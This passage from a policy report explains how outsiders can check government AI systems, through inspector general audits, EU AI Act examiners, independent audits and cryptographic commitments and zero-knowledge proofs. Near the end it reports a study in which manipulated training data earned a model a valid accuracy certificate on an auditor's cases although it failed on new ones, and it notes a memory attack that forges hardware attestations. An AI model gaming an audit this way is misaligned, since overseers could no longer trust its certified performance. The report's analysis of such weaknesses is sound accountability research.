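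Congress has stronger tools, including subpoenas and control of an agency's budget. But using them usually takes a majority, and the lawmakers who requested the DOGE audit were in the minority.

### What inspectors general found

SBA and Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about DOGE, but officials at both agencies spoke to their own inspectors general about AI.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined how the IRS checks the data behind high-impact models in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a report that Targeted News Service dates to September 24, 2026. According to Bracken, one of the five cases reviewed had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents. Managers said that staff had done the checks but that documenting them had not been a priority.

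Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the IRS, but four are enough to show that the agency did not consistently document its tests. It is much harder to establish whether staff did the undocumented checks. The inspector general accepted that they had, based on interviews with the people responsible. Full access doesn't help much when the agency never made the record. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a related problem, in which the inspector general found that unreliable performance data limited the IRS's own ability to tell whether its chatbots worked.

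The IRS agreed to standardize and document its data checks and said it had already done so. It also promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. OMB had told agencies to stop using systems that missed the deadline, so an outsider should ask whether the IRS obtained waivers or kept using the systems without permission.

The same month, SBA's inspector general published an advisory on the agency's overall management of AI. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that SBA had no final AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met.

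The advisory singled out a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. SBA had not listed the program in its inventory. The inspector general thought it was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact, so the managers needed a documented reason specific to this model. They might have one if, for example, a flag had no effect until investigators had built a separate case.

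SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. But that agreement doesn't commit SBA to changing the pilot's classification. The inspector general will close the recommendations only when SBA supplies evidence that it has carried them out.

In January 2025, DHS's inspector general published an audit of the department's AI governance. DHS had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance, but it had no plan for implementing its 2020 AI strategy. It also lacked adequate processes for checking that its AI complied with privacy and civil rights rules and that its reports of AI use were accurate. DHS agreed with all 20 recommendations. The audit covered management across the department and did not measure how often any particular system was wrong.

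Other inspectors general have found similar weaknesses. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reviewed the Department of Agriculture's 2024 AI inventory and recommended a process for updating it continually. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the department lists about 84 uses and relies on staff to report them once a year, which the inspector general warned can create a "false sense of security". FedScoop reports that AI leaders at Veterans Affairs told its inspector general they had prioritized rapid access to chat tools. The inspector general concluded that the department was not adequately managing the risks of using these tools in patient care.

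These reports are good evidence about safeguard claims, because auditors can check whether a policy, board or test document exists, but poor evidence about performance claims. Agencies lose little by agreeing to recommendations, since inspectors general can't enforce them. The Treasury payments bureau, for example, had implemented none of GAO's six recommendations five months after receiving them.

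### Examiners under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives two kinds of national bodies powers to examine high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use for welfare, policing and migration.

The market-surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can demand full access to a system's documentation and to the data its developers used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and can't settle the question through other tests. These demands go mainly to the system's provider, which is the agency itself if it developed the system. An agency that bought its system must still cooperate.

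Fundamental-rights bodies, such as equality commissions, can obtain documentation required by the Act when they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether a system violated someone's rights, they can ask the market-surveillance authority to organize a test. The Act gives them no right to the source code, but an equality commission with a discrimination complaint about a welfare score would not have to rely on the welfare office's own account.

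Police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own systems can keep the technical files on their premises, where only examiners with a security clearance may see them. Each EU country also decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

The powers took effect on August 2, 2026, but examiners may get little documentation by using them for now. In 2026 the EU postponed most duties for these high-risk systems, including the duty to prepare technical documentation, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make older systems comply. An equality commission that requests the technical documentation for a welfare score today may therefore find that no one has yet been required to prepare it.

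### Proposals for outside audits

Federal law already requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year. The agency's inspector general either does it or hires a firm. For example, the Small Business Administration's inspector general hired an accounting firm that tested some of the agency's systems and rated its security in 10 areas on a five-level scale (SBA OIG, 2026). The simplest US proposal is for Congress to require the same for AI, with the inspector general choosing the firm, paying it and publishing the results.

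Ratings like these mostly measure how well an agency manages its security, so an AI version should also require error rates for the systems it tests. An agency could have an excellent policy on testing fraud scores and still use a score that is wrong about most of the people it flags.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues propose a national database of AI incidents to help auditors decide where to look, a board to accredit and supervise auditors, and a legal right of access. Canada already requires federal automated decision systems above the lowest impact level to be peer reviewed, and at least a summary of the review to be published. However, the reviewer can come from another part of government or be a contractor hired by the agency, so the reviewer's independence may still depend mostly on the agency.

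If agencies object that audits cost too much, auditors could examine a random sample of systems. If each audit cost $200,000, an invented figure, auditing all 445 high-impact systems in the federal inventory would cost $89 million a year, while auditing a random 50 would cost $10 million. If a tenth of the 445 had a false safeguard claim, the sample would include about five of those on average. Every agency would also know that its systems could be chosen.

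They can also object that giving auditors access to sensitive records increases the risk of leaks. This is a serious concern for a system such as Mobile Fortify. Auditors could work on the agency's premises, as in the EU, or send their code to the agency and receive only the results, as Dailymotion's researchers did. Despite GAO's record of protecting sensitive data, three agencies did not answer its questions about DOGE, so the audit law would also need a penalty for refusing access.

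Vendors will want to protect their trade secrets. An agency can buy software only on the condition that auditors get access to it, although it may have to wait for existing contracts to expire. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge the audit. Publishing the sample size, test dates and error rates would help without revealing the model's weights. A fraud score's exact rules could also stay confidential.

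Auditors may also be lenient with whoever hires them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than an unfair decision. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that agencies and vendors should not choose and pay their own auditors.

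Even a good auditor can't help if the agency decides whether the audit rule applies. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software since 2023, but employers largely judge for themselves whether their software plays a big enough role in decisions for the law to apply. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The rest may have used no such software, decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or ignored the law, and the researchers couldn't tell which. A federal audit limited to high-impact systems would have the same weakness, and could have missed SBA's loan-fraud pilot. Auditors should draw their samples from all deployed systems and pilots, including those an agency classified as not high-impact, and search contracts for systems missing from the inventory.

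## Cryptographic proof of what a system did

An auditor who tests and approves a system can't tell whether the agency keeps using the same version afterwards. If the agency published the software, anyone could check, but it may want to keep the software secret to protect a vendor's trade secret or stop fraudsters from learning the rules.

New York City's medical examiner may have made this kind of unnoticed change. In 2011 the office began using a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyze mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. A state commission had approved the program and courts relied on that approval, but the office refused to show defendants the code until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) report in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that a defense expert then found a function that discarded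 some data without telling the user. He argued that the office must have added it after the approval, which cast doubt on thousands of cases. Cryptographic methods can detect such a change while keeping the code secret.

### Procedural regularity

The best-known proposal for using these methods on official decisions comes from Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*. They argue that publishing a rule doesn't settle the matter, because a person can read it and still wonder whether the agency applied it in her case. Their goal is "procedural regularity", which means that an agency decides every case under a rule it announced beforehand and applies consistently. The rule itself can stay secret. They want four guarantees:

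- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases it would decide.
- Each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the inputs.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choice.

A person who has the method and the inputs can already check the third guarantee by recomputing her result. Kroll and colleagues want to give the same assurance to people who can't see the method. They warn that agencies have to design a system for this from the start, and that a bad policy can still meet all four guarantees.

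### Commitments

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. An agency would use one for its model as follows:

1. It takes the file containing the model and picks a long random number.
2. It puts both into a public formula, which produces a short fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as the *Federal Register*, and keeps the model and the random number.
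4. If someone later sues, it gives both to the judge, who runs the formula again. If the fingerprints match, the agency had this exact model on the date of publication.

Without the random number, anyone could work out what is in the envelope by computing the fingerprints of "hold" and "pay" and seeing which one the agency had published.

Bamberger and colleagues describe a formula by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen:

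c = gᵐ × hʳ mod p

Here m is the secret, written as a number, r is the random number, and c is the fingerprint. The numbers g, h and p are public, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose g is 2, h is 3 and p is 23. If the agency's secret is 5 and its random number is 4, it calculates 32 × 81 = 2,592 and publishes the remainder, 16. An outsider can't work out the secret from the 16, because a secret of 7 with a random number of 1 also gives 16.

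With numbers this small, the agency could cheat by later claiming that its secret was 7. Real systems use a p with hundreds of digits and choose h in a way the agency can't rig, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second answer that fits under those conditions.

An agency could still publish a meaningless fingerprint or lose the random number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the missing file would have hurt the agency's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

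Commitments also help when an agency has to disclose its code. If Spain's ministry had published one for BOSCO in 2018, Civio could check whether the code it eventually receives is the version it first asked for.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else about the information. Pedersen's formula allows a simple one. Suppose the agency's secret rule gives a claimant 5 points for a new bank account and 3 for a new address. The agency commits to the 5 points as before and publishes 16. It commits to the 3 points using 3 as the random number and publishes 9, the remainder of 8 × 27.

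An outsider multiplies the two fingerprints, 16 × 9 = 144, and gets a remainder of 6. The agency then reveals only the total of the secrets, 8, and the total of the random numbers, 7. The outsider puts these into the formula and also gets 6. She now knows that the hidden points add up to 8, but not how many points the agency gave for each fact.

A model does more than add, but any program can be rewritten as a very long series of simple operations on ones and zeros. Bamberger and colleagues explain that a checker can use a suitable formula to carry out each operation on the fingerprints instead of the data. The agency then opens only the last fingerprint, which shows whether the program gave the stated answer. Newer methods compress the work so that checking a proof takes far less time than making it.

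### A benefits decision from commitment to proof

Suppose the benefits agency commits to its fraud-scoring model in January by publishing the model's fingerprint, A. In March the software gives a claimant a score of 84 and holds her payment. The agency publishes fingerprints of her file, B, and of the result, C, along with a proof that the model with fingerprint A, applied to the file with fingerprint B, gives the result with fingerprint C.

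| Who | What they see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The three fingerprints and the proof | The January model produced the sealed result from the sealed file |
| The claimant | The same, plus her file, her score and the random numbers for both | The file is correct, and the score of 84 came from it |
| A judge, if she sues | All of this, plus the model | The model follows the law |

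The proof hides the model's weights from the claimant and her file from the public. If all 100,000 proofs that year refer to fingerprint A, the agency used one model for everyone. If the fingerprint changes in June, the public knows the agency changed the model, but not how.

The agency could also prove more specific statements. Kroll and colleagues' example is a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The benefits agency could likewise rescore the claimant's file without the bank account changes and prove the result to her.

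This approach could also help when a result depends on other people's private data. SAS, the company that scored Houston's teachers, could have proved to each teacher, without disclosing its code or anyone's test scores, that it had followed its own method on all the scores. But that might not have satisfied the judge, because a proof would not reveal errors in the test scores themselves.

Few claimants will run software to check a proof. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests presenting the result simply, like a browser's warning about an insecure website. Advocacy groups could also check the proofs for everyone.

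### Fair lotteries

Random choices are hard to check because any result could have happened by chance. Kroll and colleagues discuss the Diversity Visa Lottery, which the State Department uses to choose people for 50,000 US permanent-resident visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would give different winners. The department could have repeated the draw until it liked the result, and nobody outside the department could have known. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favors people who have helped the United States, and winners may face reprisals at home because of that suspicion.

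Kroll and colleagues would replace the operating system's numbers with a single starting number, called a seed. A public formula would derive every random choice from the seed, so the same seed would always give the same winners. Several parties would contribute to the seed so that the department couldn't pick it.

For example, the department, a nonprofit and an applicant could each choose a digit and use the last digit of the sum as the seed. If they choose 4, 9 and 2, the sum is 15 and the seed is 5. Every seed is equally likely as long as at least one of them chooses at random and nobody knows the others' digits when choosing. Each party would therefore publish a commitment to its digit before anyone reveals one. The department would also commit to its code and the list of applications before the draw, then prove that running the code on that list with that seed produced the announced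 winners.

The department could still add invented applicants and give any visas they won to people it favored. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out and point to research on secure voting. Auditors could use the same kind of draw to choose which AI systems to examine, since neither they nor the agencies could control the result.

### Secret software in court

Bamberger and colleagues apply zero-knowledge proofs to what they call "verification dilemmas", in which someone has to reveal a secret to prove a fact about it. A regulator would digitally sign the approved version of a program like the DNA tool. When prosecutors presented a result in court, they would include a proof that a program with that signature had produced it from the DNA data in the case. The defendant and the court could check the proof without seeing the program.

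The regulator would first have to decide what counts as the same program. If it signed one exact file, every bug fix would need a new approval, but if it signed a more general description, staff could make some changes without one. Nobody in New York seems to have settled this, so employees in the medical examiner's office apparently decided which changes needed approval.

If the office added the function after approval, such a proof would have exposed the change. But if the approved version already contained the function, every proof would have been valid, and the expert would still have had to read the code to find it. Bamberger and colleagues agree that the office had no good reason for secrecy here. They also warn that if proofs become easy to produce, organizations may use them to withhold information they would otherwise have released.

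They suggest a similar approach for tax audits. In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general reported that the IRS had been using names such as "tea party" to choose which applicants for tax-exempt status would get extra review. Under their proposal, a review board would publish the tests that a selection program must pass, and each audit notice would include a proof that the IRS chose the taxpayer using a program that had passed them.

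### Hardware attestation

A computer chip can also certify which program ran, a method called hardware attestation. Some chips have a protected area called an enclave. When a program loads there, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) ranks enclaves best for speed and for the range of models they can run, but notes that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

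Anyone relying on attestation may also have to trust whoever has the computer. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company built a device for under $1,000 that attaches to a server's memory. They used it to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an agency or its contractor would have. Attestation therefore protects well against accidental changes, but less well against an operator determined to cheat.

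*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes having separate computers repeat the work and compare results, at least until zero-knowledge proofs become practical. This avoids relying on a chip that both sides must trust.

An agency could use a simpler method that relies on commitments alone. It would commit to its model and to every file and result, and an inspector general would open 300 cases at random and rerun them. If all 300 results matched, fewer than 1 percent of the agency's results would probably differ from the committed model's. This method wouldn't require zero-knowledge proofs, but the public would have to trust the inspector general.

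### The cost of a proof

Recent papers report very different times for proving one pass through a language model, which is enough to produce one token (a word or part of a word) or a single score:

| Model size | Time to prove one pass | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 billion weights | 16 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Just over 1 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| 13 billion | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
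| 7 billion | 388 seconds | Anchuri and colleagues |
| 13 billion | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |

The fastest figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which tested passages of 512 tokens and counted only the operations that its proofs cover. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, and found that checking its proof took 2.4 seconds. The two slowest figures come from earlier work reported in *DiFR* (2025). The papers used different methods and test conditions, so the table is only a rough guide to progress.

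Proving long written answers still takes far too much computing time. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. The 23 days may be too high, since an agency could commit to an unchanged model once and reuse the commitment.

Proving a score takes much less computing because a score needs only one pass through the model. If each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, proving 100,000 benefit decisions would take seven to ten weeks of continuous computing. Those times are for a model with a billion weights. The invented fraud score has several thousand, so its proofs should be much faster. For many scoring systems, the computing required is probably no longer the main obstacle.

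Researchers are also looking for faster methods. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can work at once. Anchuri and colleagues have the operator commit to all of the model's intermediate results and then reveal a few randomly chosen paths through them. Committing took about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. However, this method doesn't prove the whole calculation, and the operator has to reveal some of the model's weights, which a vendor may not accept.

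### Use by agencies

There is no public record of an agency using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that it applied an approved AI model to everyone. Bitan, Canetti and colleagues built a working prototype for police software that is kept secret, described in *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (2022), but did not test it in a real prosecution. Booz Allen's *Don't Take My Word for It* lists both the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology among those working on zero-knowledge proofs, but that work is research rather than use in decisions about people.

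Several Swiss cantons have offered internet voting since 2023 through a system whose servers produce cryptographic proofs that they shuffled and decrypted the ballots correctly. Elections suit the method because everyone agrees on the rule for counting votes.

An essay, *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, argues that once a government can prove compliance without exposing its secrets, refusing to do so reveals as much as an audit would. Its example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that ignored a method for proving its reserves and collapsed after spending customers' deposits. Many other exchanges didn't offer such proofs either until FTX failed, which weakens the example. An agency's refusal would reveal more if similar agencies were already publishing proofs. For now, an agency can reasonably say it has no proven product to buy.

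### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid even when the inputs are wrong. In the home-care example, the state could have proved that its formula gives 24 hours for the inputs the software received, even though one of the assessor's scores was missing. Bamberger and colleagues say that a proof about false data is meaningless in a legal dispute.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) proposes commitments and proofs at every stage from the training data to the output. If the assessor's tablet had committed to the form when she finished it, the missing score would have shown up as a mismatch. But if she had entered the wrong score, every later proof would have relied on it.

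The rule could also be unlawful. A secret model could add points for people of one nationality, and the agency could still prove that it had applied the model to everyone. The model could even single out one person through a combination of postal code, gender and birth month, as Kroll and colleagues note. Committing to the model early makes this harder, but an agency may know well in advance whom it wants to target. Someone with access to the model still has to read it, or the agency has to prove that the model doesn't use those facts.

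Officers may also rely on something other than the committed system. The agency could prove that its model gave a claimant a score of 30, even if a caseworker held her payment because of a name on a private spreadsheet. The proof would not show what the caseworker read or how long she spent on the file. In the case of the humanities grants, a perfect record of ChatGPT's answers would not have shown that DOGE planned to cancel nearly all the grants anyway.

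Finally, the agency may prove the wrong thing. It could prove that its fraud score is 98 percent accurate without disclosing how many of the people it flags are honest. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a more deliberate way to mislead an auditor. By manipulating the training data, the researchers obtained a valid certificate that a model was more than 99 percent accurate on the auditor's test cases, although it was less than 30 percent accurate on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, but the certificate covered only the auditor's cases.

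### "Don't Trust the Process"

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that problems like these affect the whole field. They write mainly about AI companies, which may exaggerate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they developed them. To check such claims without full access, researchers have to turn complicated governance questions into something a computer can verify. Paris and colleagues argue that existing methods all rely on assumptions nobody has examined properly, which leads to "systematic fallacies". Dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it. Paris and colleagues want the field to work with other disciplines and to develop non-technical checks as well.

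The experiment by Luck and colleagues is good evidence for this argument, because an outsider who saw only the certificate would have trusted a terrible model. But some loopholes can be closed. Once Luck and colleagues had identified the unexamined assumption that good results on the auditor's cases would carry over to new ones, they wrote a stricter definition of security and designed a general method that meets it. Mathematics can't close other loopholes, such as the caseworker's private spreadsheet.

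Bamberger and colleagues, writing before the critique, offer a better reply. An agency has to state exactly what it is proving, which can reveal hidden policy choices. To prove cryptographically that Hurricane Score showed no demographic bias, for example, DHS would have had to choose a measure of bias, a test group and an acceptable difference. Critics could then have objected to those choices. This benefit depends on the agency publishing the exact statement in language people can understand, not just announcing that it has a proof.

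Defenders can also answer that a proof doesn't have to cover everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, because each layer is only as strong as its weakest part. A benefits agency could prove that it used the approved model while an inspector general checked a sample of files and watched caseworkers. The critique applies most to an agency that offers a proof as a reason to keep the inspector general out.
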